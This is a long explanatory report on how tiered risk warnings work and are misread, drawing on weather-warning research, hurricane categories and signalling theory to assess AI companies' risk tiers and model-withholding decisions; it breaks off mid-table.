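Suppose that withholding a model costs $200 million in lost sales but brings $50 million worth of publicity. A company with a dangerous model expects a release to cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost trust, so it gains $350 million by withholding. For a company with a safe model, the expected harm from release is only $10 million, so withholding would leave it $140 million worse off. Only the company with the dangerous model withholds it, so outsiders can tell from the decision which model is dangerous. If the word "Critical" alone brought the publicity, both companies would use it, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart by the label.

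The inference fails if the publicity is worth $250 million, because the company with the safe model would then gain $60 million by withholding it too. It also fails if the company had some other reason to wait, such as a shortage of computing power. Outsiders have to consider both possibilities when a company holds back a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

A visible expense is not enough by itself to make a tier informative. Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, studied senders who can talk and also publicly destroy money. He proved that talk can influence the receiver in this setting only if it could have done so without the burned money. Withholding a dangerous model works differently in the example because it is more worthwhile for a company that has seen the danger than for one that hasn't.

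A tier can become a costly signal if it triggers safeguards the company would rather not pay for. A high rating is more believable because the company has less reason to invent it. The same cost makes a low rating harder to trust, as with Anthropic's old policy.

Companies can also make their statements more informative by limiting what they can say. Wolitzky distinguishes cheap talk from evidence the receiver can check, and from cases where the sender commits to a disclosure rule in advance. Test results that outsiders can reproduce are checkable evidence. A frontier safety framework is closer to a commitment, though a weak one if the company can rewrite it at any time.

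A company that commits to a rule can still choose thresholds that suit itself rather than its customers. Suppose half of all models are safe, and customers buy a model only if they are at least 75% sure it is. A company with a perfect test would sell half its models. If it committed to a laxer test that passes every safe model and a third of the unsafe ones, 75% of the models that passed would be safe. Customers would then buy them all, and the company would sell two thirds of its models. Wolitzky works through a similar case. The customers understand the test perfectly and are still willing to buy, but a stricter threshold would serve them better.

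### Scoring warnings against what happened

Readers could also learn how much a tier means by comparing ratings with outcomes over time. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) describes a way to do this, developed for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology. The people who run a warning service choose the thresholds between tiers, a weight w for how much each threshold matters, and a number α between 0 and 1 that sets how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A forecaster's score adds a penalty of αw for every threshold that the weather crossed but the warning did not, and (1−α)w for every threshold that the warning crossed but the weather did not, so lower scores are better.

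For heavy rain, Taggart and colleagues set thresholds at 50 and 100 mm a day, with weights of 1 and 4, and an α of 0.75. A forecaster loses 3.75 points for giving no warning before 120 mm of rain, and 1.25 for giving the top warning before a dry day. Forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the highest tier for which the chance of that much rain or more exceeds 25%. This is the cost-loss rule again, with a ratio of 1−α, so the warnings that score best are the ones a user with that ratio would want.

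Cruder targets can do the opposite. The Bureau wanted its fire weather warnings to catch at least 70% of dangerous days, with no more than 40% false alarms. Taggart and colleagues point out that a forecaster who is comfortably above 70% late in the year but has too many false alarms would do best by warning only when fire danger is almost certain.

They tried their own score on two years of forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales. Of 78,713 cases, only 114 reached the top tier, or about 1 in 690. The Bureau's official forecasts gave the top warning in 65 of those cases, while an automated system gave it in 27. But the official forecasts also gave the top warning 154 times when the rain fell short of that tier, compared with 21 for the automated system. These differences roughly cancelled out, and the difference between the overall scores was not statistically significant. Even with tens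 of thousands of forecasts, they could not establish which system was better for a user with those priorities.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are much harder to score than forecasts of heavy rain. If no catastrophe has happened, every high rating counts as a false alarm, and a company that never gives one gets a perfect score. Suppose a pessimist thinks models in the top tier bring a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, and an optimist thinks 0.1%. The chance of a century with no catastrophe is 37% if the pessimist is right and 90% if the optimist is. Such a century would shift the odds towards the optimist by a factor of only about 2.5, even if we ignore the effect of safeguards.

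A score also needs tiers with clear boundaries. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, extended the method to warnings that combine a hazard's likelihood and severity. They note that two forecasters who agree on every probability can still issue different warnings when the categories are vague. The UK Met Office describes the impacts behind its warnings mostly in words and checks them subjectively.

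Even precise categories can produce misleading warnings. In one of Taggart and Wilke's examples, one forecast gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme weather, and another gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. If a service warns only when a single category reaches 10%, it warns about the milder forecast but not the more dangerous one. Taggart and Wilke fix this by basing the warning on the chance of moderate weather or worse, which is 27% in the more dangerous forecast. An AI company that assessed each level of harm separately could make the same mistake.

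Companies could still score predictions about more common events, such as whether a model will pass a given test or how long outside testers will need to get past its filters. A good record on these would be evidence of careful judgement, though it wouldn't show that the company was right about catastrophes.

### How realistic are these models?

The cost-loss model assumes that users know the chance of harm in each tier, but AI companies rarely give one. The shop in the earlier example might assume that the tiers are evenly spaced and that tier 2 of 5 means about a 20% chance. It would then put an engineer on call in 20 extra weeks and lose $40,000 on average. Stanford's *Value-of-Information*, a short tutorial, gives the standard result that free information cannot make a decision maker worse off, but this assumes that they interpret the information correctly. An extra tier can harm a reader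 who has to guess what the labels mean, and publishing a rough probability would probably help more than adding another tier.

Users may also respond less after false alarms. Roulston and Smith assign dollar values to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Answering the boy's cry costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $600 in total. The boy should therefore call whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers stopped coming after far fewer false alarms than that.

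Roulston and Smith then let people's willingness to act depend on the probability threshold for issuing a warning. In their simplest version, the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so 60% comply if the forecaster warns only above a 60% chance. If every forecast probability is equally common, the best threshold is about 58%, even when protection costs almost nothing. This is close to the 60% threshold that the UK's severe weather service used for early warnings at the time. But the result depends on an assumed link between false alarms and compliance, which Roulston and Smith say is poorly understood. They also found that raising the threshold saves less than 5% when dangerous events are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms.

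An extra tier might also protect the top tier's reputation. A forecaster could use a lower tier to alert people who can easily take precautions at a 10% chance of harm, and keep the top tier for chances above 60%. This would work as long as people judged each tier by its own record, rather than losing patience with the whole scale after false alarms.

Reputation can also make a biased sender more honest. Blume and colleagues describe a model in which the receiver has some information of its own and the sender wants to seem honest. If the sender wants this strongly enough, it reveals everything. This suggests that outside testing is useful even when it covers only part of what an AI company reports, because the company can't be sure which claims outsiders can check.

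Finally, a tier may be useful for directing people's attention, even if it doesn't lead straight to a protective action. Suppose a security manager receives 200 notices a year, 10 of which matter, and has time to read 20. Reading 20 at random would turn up one important notice on average. If a top tier marks 20 notices, including 8 of the important ones, reading those would turn up 8. The cost-loss model can account for this by treating reading as an action that takes very little effort and is therefore worth taking at a much lower chance of harm than shutting down a server.

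The benefit shrinks quickly if too many notices get the top tier. If 100 of the 200 notices get it, including 9 of the important ones, the manager will find fewer than 2 important notices on average by reading 20 of those 100. An even higher tier could then help by marking the most urgent notices.

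## Do tiered weather warnings change what people do?

Higher-tier weather warnings worry people more, but their effect on what people do is smaller and less certain. Much of the evidence comes from the UK and Switzerland, where researchers have studied responses to real and hypothetical storms. They tested whether people do more when the tier is higher, and whether they do more when the warning also describes the likely damage.

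### How the UK sets its colours

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, issues yellow, amber and red warnings, with red the highest. Since 2011 these have been impact-based, meaning they take account of what the weather may do to people and property as well as how strong it will be. Forecasters choose the colour from a grid that plots likelihood against the severity of the impacts.

Taylor, Summers and colleagues explain in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (2023) that a red warning always means severe impacts are likely. Amber can mean that moderate impacts are likely, or that severe impacts are possible but unlikely. Yellow covers even more combinations of likelihood and severity.

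A warning's colour depends on both severity and likelihood, so different forecasts can get the same colour. In an invented example, a 60% chance of £10 million in damage and a 10% chance of £60 million both average £6 million, so they could reasonably share a colour. But people might prepare for them differently. A family might cancel a trip in the first case, while in the second it could make more sense to keep the plan and check the forecast again in the morning. The Met Office publishes the grid of severity and likelihood on its website, but its app and the news media usually show only the colour.

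The colours also depend on local conditions. Forecasters may issue an amber wind warning at lower wind speeds in a place where strong winds are rare and buildings are more vulnerable to them.

### Do people do more when the tier is higher?

Storm Doris crossed the UK on 23 February 2017, with gusts of up to 94 mph. About seven weeks later, Taylor, Kause and Summers surveyed 552 people in England and Wales online for *Preparing for Doris* (2019). They used postcodes to work out whether each person had been in a yellow warning area, in an amber warning area or on the border between the two.

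The researchers showed participants the warning map again and asked them to rate the risk in their area from 0 to 100. After allowing for differences such as age, income and trust in the Met Office, people in amber areas rated the impacts 11 points more likely and 9 points more severe than people in yellow areas did. They were also 10 points more concerned.

The warning's colour made no clear difference to behaviour. The 315 people who remembered a wind warning chose from a list of 20 responses, such as shopping early or securing things around their property. People in amber areas were not clearly more likely to have taken precautions, or to say they would respond if they saw the warning again.

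This doesn't establish that the colour had no effect. The odds of having taken a precaution were an estimated 22% lower in yellow areas than in amber ones, but the margin of error runs from 57% lower to 40% higher. Taylor and colleagues also found that more concerned people were more likely to act. At that rate, 10 extra points of concern would go with roughly 20% to 35% higher odds of acting. The survey could easily have missed an effect of that size.

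Many people were also unsure which colour applied to them. Looking at the map, 80% of people in amber areas correctly picked amber, but only 52% of those in yellow areas picked yellow, and 32% picked amber. The Met Office also gave each region a single warning level, which was amber for everyone in the survey, so the mistake was understandable. The survey included no one who had been under a red warning or without a warning, so it can't show whether people respond to red, or to having any warning at all.

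In the 2023 paper, Taylor and colleagues removed the confusion about location. They ran an online experiment with 550 people, half from London and half from Yorkshire and the Humber. One group of 184 read that the Met Office had issued a wind warning for their area and saw only its colour. They saw yellow, amber and red warnings in random order and rated how likely they would be to take each of seven precautions, including checking for updates, avoiding travel and protecting their property.

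| Warning | Concern (0 to 100) | Intention to take precautions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 44 | 2.8 |
| Amber | 54 | 3.2 |
| Red | 71 | 3.7 |

Each step up in warning colour raised people's intentions to act by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much their answers varied). This is a moderate effect, but the study's design probably exaggerated it. Participants who had just rated an amber warning may have felt that a red one should score higher, whereas people in a real storm usually see one colour at a time.

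The order of the colours was also unclear to some people. About 26% of the group were more concerned by yellow than by amber, and 19% were more concerned by amber than by red. Red may stand out because it has only one meaning, and because the Met Office typically issues no more than two red warnings a year, which get heavy news coverage.

*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* (Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues, 2020) reports a Swiss experiment run with the weather app Wetter-Alarm. Between December 2018 and February 2019, the app's users received real wind warnings with a link to a short survey. The researchers analysed 2,615 replies, and studied behaviour among the 1,426 people who said the warning affected their safety or daily routine. They scored each person from 1 (planned to do nothing) to 5 (had already cancelled activities or taken other protective measures).

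People who received a severe warning scored 0.21 points higher than people who received a moderate one, after allowing for other differences. The tier explained only about 1% of the variation in scores.

Even this small effect may not come from the tier. The app issued severe warnings when forecasters expected stronger winds, and about a third of participants replied during the storm, so people may have been responding to the wind. They may also have been responding to the advice, since moderate warnings told people to drive slowly and close their windows, while severe ones told them to avoid forests and secure loose items.

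### Does it help to describe the damage?

A colour alone gives people little idea of what will happen, so some weather services also describe the likely impacts. In 2015, researchers in New Zealand tested this with 1,364 people and an imaginary warning of strong winds. Half received a warning based on wind speed, and half received an impact-based one. The second group felt more threatened and concerned, and better understood what the wind might do.

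*To act or not to act*, a doctoral thesis on weather warnings (Weyrich, 2020), found that people who saw warnings with impact wording were no more likely to plan precautions such as driving more carefully, avoiding outdoor work and securing loose objects. But they were more likely to say they would check other sources, and less likely to say they would do nothing differently. So the impact wording changed some intentions, and looking for more information is a sensible first response to a warning.

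The New Zealand warnings didn't include advice on what to do. Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of impact-based warnings and behavioural recommendations for extreme weather events*, tested advice and descriptions of impacts separately. They asked 1,121 people in German-speaking Switzerland to imagine they were hiking in the foothills of the Jura mountains when a thunderstorm warning appeared on their phones, half an hour before it took effect.

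All participants received the same storm category and the same figures for wind, hail and rain. Some also received a list of possible impacts, such as flash floods and falling trees. Others also received advice, such as sheltering in a building or car, and some received both. All participants then rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5.

| Warning | "I would stop the hike at once" | "I know how to respond" |
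|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| With advice | 3.95 | 4.17 |
| With impacts | 4.01 | 3.95 |
| With both | 4.22 | 4.26 |

Advice did more to help people understand how to respond, while describing the impacts did slightly more to make them want to stop. Combining the two worked best, raising the intention to stop by 0.36 points, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Weyrich reports a much larger effect of 1.31 standard deviations when comparing the standard warning with the other three combined, but the averages imply only about 0.2.

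Impact wording also helped with flood warnings. *Exploring protective decision-making in the context of impact-based flood warnings* describes an experiment in which people rated how likely they were to make a specific protective decision in nine imaginary scenarios. Those who read about the possible impacts gave higher ratings than those who read only about the flood hazard.

The advantage disappeared with real warnings. In the Wetter-Alarm experiment, Weyrich and colleagues randomly assigned people to receive either the app's standard warning or one with a few extra phrases about impacts, such as traffic disruption and damage to roofs. The phrases made people very slightly more concerned, but the two groups did almost exactly the same amount to protect themselves.

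Telling people how likely the impacts are can also reduce their response. In the UK experiment, the other participants saw amber and red warnings that gave the likelihood and severity in words, and some of them also saw the grid. They were less concerned and less inclined to take precautions when an amber warning described severe but unlikely impacts than when it described moderate but likely ones, a difference that the colour alone does not show. Among those who saw the grid, average concern was 54 for the unlikely impacts and 61 for the likely ones.

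A weaker response to unlikely impacts can be reasonable. By the cost-loss rule, people should ignore a small chance of harm if the precaution is expensive. They should still take cheap precautions, and Taylor and colleagues suggest explicitly telling people to keep checking the forecast. An AI company that "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability could similarly name a few inexpensive steps that make sense even if the model turns out not to have the capability.

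People may also adjust a warning for something the forecaster has already taken into account. Londoners were more concerned by amber warnings than people in Yorkshire and the Humber, where strong winds are more common. People there may have thought their area could cope better, without realising that the colours already allow for this. After Storm Doris, only 37% of people knew that red warnings require stronger winds in windy areas. OpenAI's High rating, by contrast, doesn't account for safeguards, so readers do need to adjust for them.

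### Why do the results differ?

Weyrich and colleagues think fear explains why impact wording worked for the imaginary hike but not for real storms. People imagining a storm can think calmly about a list of impacts, but people in a real one react to the threat itself, and the standard warning may already frighten them enough. They note that people did more when the wind was close or had already arrived than when it was more than six hours away.

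But the participants didn't report much fear. On average, they rated their agreement that the warning made them concerned for their safety at only about 2 out of 5. The scoring could also have produced the effect of timing. Someone who had already slowed down in the wind scored 4, while someone who planned the night before to cancel a trip scored only 3. People who replied closer to the storm had more time to act, so they would tend to score higher even if they weren't afraid.

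More ordinary explanations could account for the difference between the two Swiss experiments. The hikers read a much longer list of impacts, and they were facing a serious storm in the open with half an hour to spare. The app users read a few phrases about wind, and none of their storms reached the app's top tier. About 91% of those who considered the warning relevant had already acted or planned to, so better wording could have made little difference.

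The app's advice is probably not the main reason. Both versions of its warning included advice, so people may have had less need for information about impacts. But among hikers who received advice, adding that information still raised the intention to stop from 3.95 to 4.22.

We can't explain these mixed results by whether the storm was imagined or real. The New Zealanders were responding to an imaginary storm, and the impact wording didn't lead them to plan more precautions. After Storm Doris, the warning's colour made no clear difference even to what people said they would do in future. The type of precaution may matter more. Stopping a hike protects the hiker from immediate danger, whereas many of the New Zealand precautions protected property.

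| Study | Storm | What differed | Effect on precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, Storm Doris | Real, recalled later | Yellow or amber | No clear effect, with a wide margin of error |
| Taylor and colleagues, UK experiment | Imagined | Yellow, amber or red | Moderate rise in intentions at each step |
| Weyrich and colleagues, Swiss app | Real | Moderate or severe | Small rise, partly in behaviour and partly in plans |
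| Weyrich and colleagues, Swiss app | Real | Impact wording | None |
| Weyrich and colleagues, Swiss hike | Imagined | Impact wording and advice | Moderate rise in intentions with both |
| New Zealand experiment | Imagined | Impact wording | More information-seeking, but no more protective action planned |

PreventionWeb's *How effective are impact-based warnings* also describes the research on impact wording as mixed, with better evidence that such wording raises perceived risk than that it changes what people do. The results for tiers are similar.

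### From intention to behaviour

Outside experiments, people can miss a warning. After Doris, only 57% of people remembered seeing or receiving a wind warning, despite heavy media coverage, though some may have forgotten it in the weeks since. People also have to decide that a warning concerns them. Only 54% of the Swiss app users thought theirs affected their safety or routine, and 61% of those had already changed or cancelled their activities, which is about a third of all respondents. These users were probably more responsive than most people, since they had installed a weather app and volunteered for a survey about it.

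It isn't clear how much of this was due to the warnings. People can also learn about a storm by looking out of the window, talking to a neighbour or finding that their train isn't running. To measure the effect of a warning, researchers would need to compare people who received it with people who had the same weather but no warning. Neither the Doris survey nor the Swiss app experiment included an unwarned group.

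Both studies also relied on people's own reports of what they did. Taylor and colleagues found that people more interested in weather reported taking more precautions during Doris but weren't clearly more likely to plan them for a future storm. They may simply have remembered the warning and their response to it better.

Personal experience predicted people's responses better than the warning's colour did. People who had previously suffered harm or inconvenience from strong winds had nearly twice the odds of taking precautions during Storm Doris, and of planning to respond to a similar warning. Each extra point of trust in the Met Office, on a five-point scale, also nearly doubled the odds of planning to respond.

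### Do the warnings reduce harm?

Even if a warning changes behaviour, the change may not prevent any harm. *Research gaps and challenges for impact-based forecasts and warnings* (Potter, Kox and colleagues, 2025) draws on three international workshops to identify what researchers still need to measure, including how people respond, what losses they avoid, and how much more useful impact-based warnings are than traditional ones. Workshop participants suggested tracking mobile phone movements, recording people's actions through an app, and comparing events with and without impact-based warnings.

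The weather is usually worse in an amber area than in a yellow one, so some people there would stay at home whatever the warning's colour. If phone data showed that fewer people travelled in the amber area, the warning might explain only part of the difference. Researchers could get a fairer comparison from places on either side of a boundary between colours, where the weather is nearly the same. They would still need to work out how many of the cancelled journeys would have ended in an accident.

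Deaths are easier to count during heatwaves, but an alert's effect on them is also hard to measure. Suppose 110 people die on a hot day with an alert and 100 die on a slightly cooler day without one. If 115 people would have died on the hot day without the alert, it saved five lives, even though comparing the two days makes it look useless or harmful. Researchers have to estimate how many people would have died without the alert, for example from equally hot days before alerts began, while allowing for changes in the population and in healthcare.

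*How to evaluate England's Weather-Health Alerting system*, by Madera, Thompson and colleagues, describes work completed in 2024 to prepare for an evaluation of this kind. The researchers analysed who had registered for the alerts, interviewed people involved and set out how the alerts are supposed to improve health. They then made recommendations for a full evaluation.

Longer notice doesn't always save more lives. Weyrich and colleagues cite research on US tornadoes in which warnings up to about 15 minutes ahead reduced deaths, while earlier warnings were associated with more deaths than no warning at all. Earlier notice from an AI company about a dangerous capability may not be better either, because people who hear about it months ahead could lose interest before they need to act.

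The wider evidence on warnings is also patchy. The critical review *Creating effective flood warnings* identifies 21 elements of a flood warning, some with better evidence than others. In *Building the evidence on effective early warning systems*, Lloyd's Register Foundation notes a lack of systematic reviews of whether such systems work and describes one it is carrying out. Weather services have often had to choose their warning designs before such evidence was available. In *Should we really do impact forecasts?*, Mühlhofer, Kaderli and Willemse (2025) report that Switzerland's national weather service, MeteoSwiss, has found the change to impact-based forecasting slow, partly because impact data are sparse.

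### What happens when forecasters disagree?

In November 2017, four Swiss weather services issued different rain warnings for the area around Lake Lugano. MeteoSwiss gave a yellow warning of up to 70 mm in 24 hours. Meteocentrale, a private company, gave a purple warning, its highest tier, for more than 100 mm. The other two services' warnings were between these. Weyrich reports that 50 mm fell.

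Weather services can also issue different colours for the same forecast. Under the thresholds they used at the time, Meteonews would have issued a red warning for 95 km/h gusts in the lowlands, and MeteoSwiss an orange one. Meteocentrale would also have issued an orange warning, but orange was the lowest of its three main tiers and the third of five at MeteoSwiss.

MeteoSwiss also has a policy of limiting false alarms, because the authorities may respond to its serious warnings by deploying police, firefighters and civil defence at considerable expense. Private forecasters have more freedom to issue false alarms. Weyrich followed the four services between August and November 2017 and found that, in most cases, at least one private service gave a more severe warning than MeteoSwiss. Anthropic's old policy gave the company a similar reason to avoid declaring a high tier.

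Weyrich's team tested how people handle such differences by asking people in German-speaking Switzerland to imagine they had planned a birthday barbecue on the shore of Lake Lugano. Each person saw two warnings of heavy rain for that weekend and rated how much they agreed with two possible responses, from 1 to 5. The researchers analysed 1,195 replies.

| The two warnings | Would cancel the party | Would look for more information |
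|---|---|---|
| Same forecast, same scale | 3.88 | 3.20 |
| Same forecast, different scales | 3.70 | 3.46 |
| Different forecasts, same scale | 3.78 | 3.39 |
| Different forecasts, different scales | 3.56 | 3.63 |

People were least willing to cancel when the two warnings differed in both forecast and scale, which was partly reasonable because the second forecast was milder. The clearest evidence that inconsistency does harm comes from people who saw the same forecast on two different scales. They had no new reason to doubt that it would rain heavily, but their willingness to cancel was 0.18 points lower, or a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. They were also more inclined to look for more information, which could help if there is time but delay them if there isn't.

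A shared scale would remove this kind of confusion, and 44% of the participants who regularly consulted weather information wanted a single, harmonised warning from the national authorities. But a single warning could hide uncertainty. Peter Sandman, a risk communication expert whose objection Weyrich discusses, argues that official advice to "speak with one voice" wrongly assumes the public can't handle disagreement among experts. In another experiment Weyrich cites, when successive forecasts disagreed, people trusted them less but were more likely to take precautions.

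This problem is harder for AI companies because their scales don't match and they usually rate different models rather than the same event. Even with common definitions, they should publish separate judgements. If two companies tested the same model and disagreed about how dangerous it was, a hospital would be better off knowing about the disagreement than seeing one agreed tier.

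## How do people misread hurricane categories?

The Saffir-Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by wind speed alone, but water causes most of the direct deaths from hurricanes in the United States. People often treat the category as a measure of a storm's total danger. Many also assume that each step up the scale adds about the same amount of damage. Some relax when a storm's category falls, even if the flood risk has hardly changed.

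### What the categories measure

Herb Saffir, a wind engineer, and Bob Simpson, a meteorologist, developed the scale in the early 1970s. According to the National Hurricane Center's *The Saffir-Simpson Hurricane Wind Scale* (2021), a storm's category depends on its highest one-minute average wind speed at ten metres above open ground. The last column of the table compares the damage from past storms, using figures for 1900 to 2005 that *Perceptions of Hurricane Destructiveness and Self-Reported Likelihood of Evacuation* (Stewart, 2008) takes from earlier research.

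| Category | Sustained wind (mph) | Official description of wind damage | Average damage, with Category 1 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74–95 | Some | 1 |
| 2 | 96–110 | Extensive | 7 |
| 3 | 111–129 | Devastating | 18 |
| 4 | 130–156 | Catastrophic | 98 |
| 5 | 157 or more | Catastrophic | 144 |

The scale used to cover more than wind. Forecasters in the 1970s and 1980s used the air pressure at a storm's centre as a stand-in for wind speed, because aircraft did not routinely measure hurricane winds accurately until 1990. Each category also included a range for storm surge, the rise in sea level that a storm causes at the coast. According to an older version reproduced by the National Park Service, the strongest hurricanes could flood the lower floors of buildings near the shore and force people to leave low ground up to ten miles inland.

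The National Hurricane Center removed pressure and surge ranges from the Saffir-Simpson scale in 2010. The surge ranges had often been wrong, because surge also depends on the storm's size, speed and angle of approach, and on the shape of the coast. Hurricane Ike, a Category 2 storm, brought a surge of about 20 feet to Texas in 2008, while Hurricane Charley, a small Category 4 storm, brought only about 7 feet to Florida in 2004. Removing the ranges made the scale more accurate, but anyone who knew the earlier version had learned that a higher category meant a higher surge.

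### Taking a wind rating for the whole danger

In *New data from the past ten years reveal increased prominence of freshwater*, Brennan, Brown and Pope compared the causes of direct deaths from Atlantic storms in the United States over two periods. Direct deaths are those caused by the storm's forces, such as drownings or deaths from falling trees. The figures exclude deaths from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico because they had no specific recorded cause.

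| Cause | Share of direct deaths, 1963–2012 | Share of direct deaths, 2013–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Storm surge | 49% | 11% |
| Flooding from rain | 27% | 57% |
| Wind | 8% | 12% |
| Surf and rip currents | 6% | 15% |
| Accidents offshore | 6% | 3% |
| Tornadoes | 3% | 2% |
| Other | 1% | 1% |

The scale rates a hazard that caused about a tenth of direct deaths in each period. *Continental United States direct Atlantic tropical cyclone fatalities* (Muller, Idzik and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2024 and attributed 36% of deaths since 1963 to flooding from rain and 33% to storm surge.

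Wind speed still matters. Hurricane Helene's winds killed 65 people in 2024, nearly all through falling trees, while its floods and landslides killed 94, according to EarthSky. Storms also kill people indirectly, for example through carbon monoxide from generators or a lack of medical care. Brennan and colleagues counted almost as many indirect deaths as direct ones between 2013 and 2022, and three quarters of the indirect deaths followed hurricanes of Category 3 or above. These storms often cut power over a wide area for a long time, so the category gives people some idea of how hard the following weeks may be.

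Hurricane categories are based on wind speed, but people also use them to decide whether to evacuate. *An experimental test of risk perceptions under a new hurricane classification system* (Mol, Bloemendaal and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of people affected by Hurricane Sally, which came ashore in 2020 as a Category 2 storm and dropped about 30 inches of rain. Several said they usually left only for a Category 3 or above, and many said the rain had surprised them. Cassie O'Connor, a doctoral student studying evacuation at the University of South Florida, told WUSF that residents often ignore flooding and surge because they base their decisions on the wind scale.

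Hurricane categories are based only on wind speed. Evacuating only for a Category 3 or higher is therefore a reasonable rule for someone in a sturdy house on high ground, where wind is the main danger, but someone living beside a river who followed it could drown in flooding from a Category 1.

### Assuming that the steps are equal

Numbering hurricane categories from 1 to 5 makes them look evenly spaced. The wind speeds nearly are, but damage rises much more steeply. A Category 5 hurricane has winds about twice as fast as a Category 1, but has done 144 times as much damage on average. The National Hurricane Center's rule of thumb is that damage rises about fourfold with each category. Historically, damage has risen about 3.5-fold per category on average, though the steps vary a lot. It rose more than fivefold from Category 3 to Category 4, but only by about half from Category 4 to Category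 5.

Stewart, a psychologist at the University of Georgia, tested whether people know this. In September 2008, between the landfalls of Hurricanes Gustav and Ike, interviewers telephoned 396 residents of Gulf Coast counties. About 94% said they had at least some understanding of the categories. The interviewers then asked them to count the damage from a direct hit by a Category 1 hurricane as 1 and rate the damage from each higher category on a scale up to 1,000.

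Of the 351 people who answered in full, only 16% gave damage estimates that rose by more with each category. Another 40% raised their estimates by roughly equal amounts. The remaining 44% gave estimates that rose steeply by Category 3 and then levelled off, perhaps because they were nearing the top of the scale. Stewart had set no upper limit in an earlier survey of 402 coastal residents, and nobody's answers levelled off. Stewart's accounts of that survey differ on how many people saw equal steps between categories. The 2008 report gives both 50% and 64%, and the conference paper *US Gulf Coast residents underestimate hurricane destructive potential* gives 63%. In another of Stewart's studies, 75% of students saw equal steps.

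On average, people overestimated the difference between Categories 1 and 2, rating a Category 2 at least 100 times as destructive as a Category 1, when the true figure is about 7. But they could underestimate the differences between higher categories. For example, someone who rated Categories 2 to 5 as 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 times as destructive as a Category 1 would think a Category 5 was four times as bad as a Category 2, but past storms suggest about 21 times.

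These perceptions were related to people's evacuation plans. Residents whose estimates accelerated gave the lowest damage estimates overall, yet they rated their likelihood of evacuating if officials recommended it at 5.7 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.1 for those who saw equal steps.

Stewart also tried replacing the category with a description of damage. Half the participants were asked about a hurricane of a given category, such as Category 3. The others were told instead how much more damage the storm could do than when it first became a hurricane, which for Category 3 was 18 times as much. At Category 2, people given only the category were unsure whether they would leave, while those given the comparison were moderately likely to. The comparison also made people more likely to say they would leave at Category 3, but it made no clear difference at Category 5, when most already planned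 to go. The gains at Categories 2 and 3 are useful because 30 of the 50 most damaging US hurricanes were in those categories.

The size of the multiplier may not be what persuaded them. The new wording also implied that the storm had grown since it formed, which is alarming in itself, and it left out the category number, so people couldn't apply a rule such as "leave for a 3".

Living through a hurricane can make people more likely to misread the categories. The category describes the strongest winds, which blow only near the centre, so most people in a storm's path get something weaker. Hurricane Wilma reached south-west Florida in 2005 as a Category 3, but most communities in Miami-Dade, Broward and Palm Beach counties had Category 1 or 2 winds. Residents there could easily conclude that they had come through a Category 3 without much trouble. Stewart suggests that people may discount later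 warnings for this reason.

### When the category falls

Hurricane Florence's winds reached about 150 mph on 11 September 2018, which made it a Category 4. When it came ashore in North Carolina three days later, its winds had dropped to about 90 mph, and it was a Category 1. *Hurricane Florence* (Stewart and Berg, 2019), the National Hurricane Center's official report on the storm, describes the flooding it caused.

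On the morning of 11 September, forecasters predicted that surge would flood the worst-hit part of the coast to a depth of 6 to 12 feet. They raised this to 9 to 13 feet later that day, then lowered it to 7 to 11 feet as the winds weakened. The category fell from 4 to 1, but the top of the surge forecast fell by only 2 feet. Florence was growing and slowing down, which made up for much of the loss in wind speed. The surge reached 8 to 11 feet along the Neuse River and its tributaries. The slow movement also kept rain falling on the same places, and one site recorded almost 36 inches, about a foot more than the state's previous record for a tropical storm.

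*Hurricane rating system fails to account for deadly rain* (Borenstein and Breed, 2018) describes two people who stayed home during Hurricane Florence. Wayne Mills of New Bern, on the Neuse, thought he could stick it out once the category fell, and said he would definitely have left for a Category 4. Famous Roberts, a corrections officer in nearby Trenton, said the drop was one reason his household stayed until floodwater forced them out. Marshall Shepherd, a meteorologist, thought Florence became more dangerous after it fell to Category 2, and wanted forecasters to stop using the words "downgraded" and "weakened".

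Forecasters had predicted a major flood four or five days before landfall. Bill Lapenta, who ran the federal forecasting centres, said forecasters had made it very clear that weaker winds would not reduce the flooding or surge. Either people like Mills didn't hear that warning, or they gave the category more weight. Two interviews are too few to tell how common this reaction was, and some relief would have been reasonable, since the danger from wind had gone down.

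The deaths from Florence don't show that the lower category misled people either. Of the 22 people the storm killed directly, 17 died in floods caused by rain, four from wind, one in a tornado and none from the surge. Sixteen of the 17 flood deaths involved vehicles, and several victims had driven onto closed or washed-out roads. Some may have stayed in the area because of the lower category, but Stewart and Berg don't report why they were there. A warning not to drive through floodwater would probably have been more relevant to them than a better hurricane scale.

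### A scale that includes water

The Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which Bloemendaal and others proposed in 2021, rates wind, surge and rain separately from 1 to 5 and combines them into one category. It uses the Saffir-Simpson ratings for wind. The overall category is at least the highest of the three ratings, and it goes up by one if two hazards share the same rating of 3 or more. For example, a storm rated 3 for wind, 3 for surge and 1 for rain is a Category 4. The maximum is 6, for a storm with two hazards rated 5, or with two rated 4 and one rated 5.

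Mol and colleagues tested the new scale on 4,000 residents of US coastal states from Texas to Maine. Bloemendaal was on the team, but the researchers had published their predictions and methods before collecting the data, which made it harder to pick favourable results. They ran the experiment online between 30 October and 1 November 2024, when no storm threatened the mainland. Each participant imagined living in "Home City" and read warnings about ten invented hurricanes in random order.

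| Storm | Wind (rating) | Surge (rating) | Rain (rating) | Saffir-Simpson category | New category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda | 70 mph (0) | 4 ft (1) | 8 in (1) | Below 1 | 1 |
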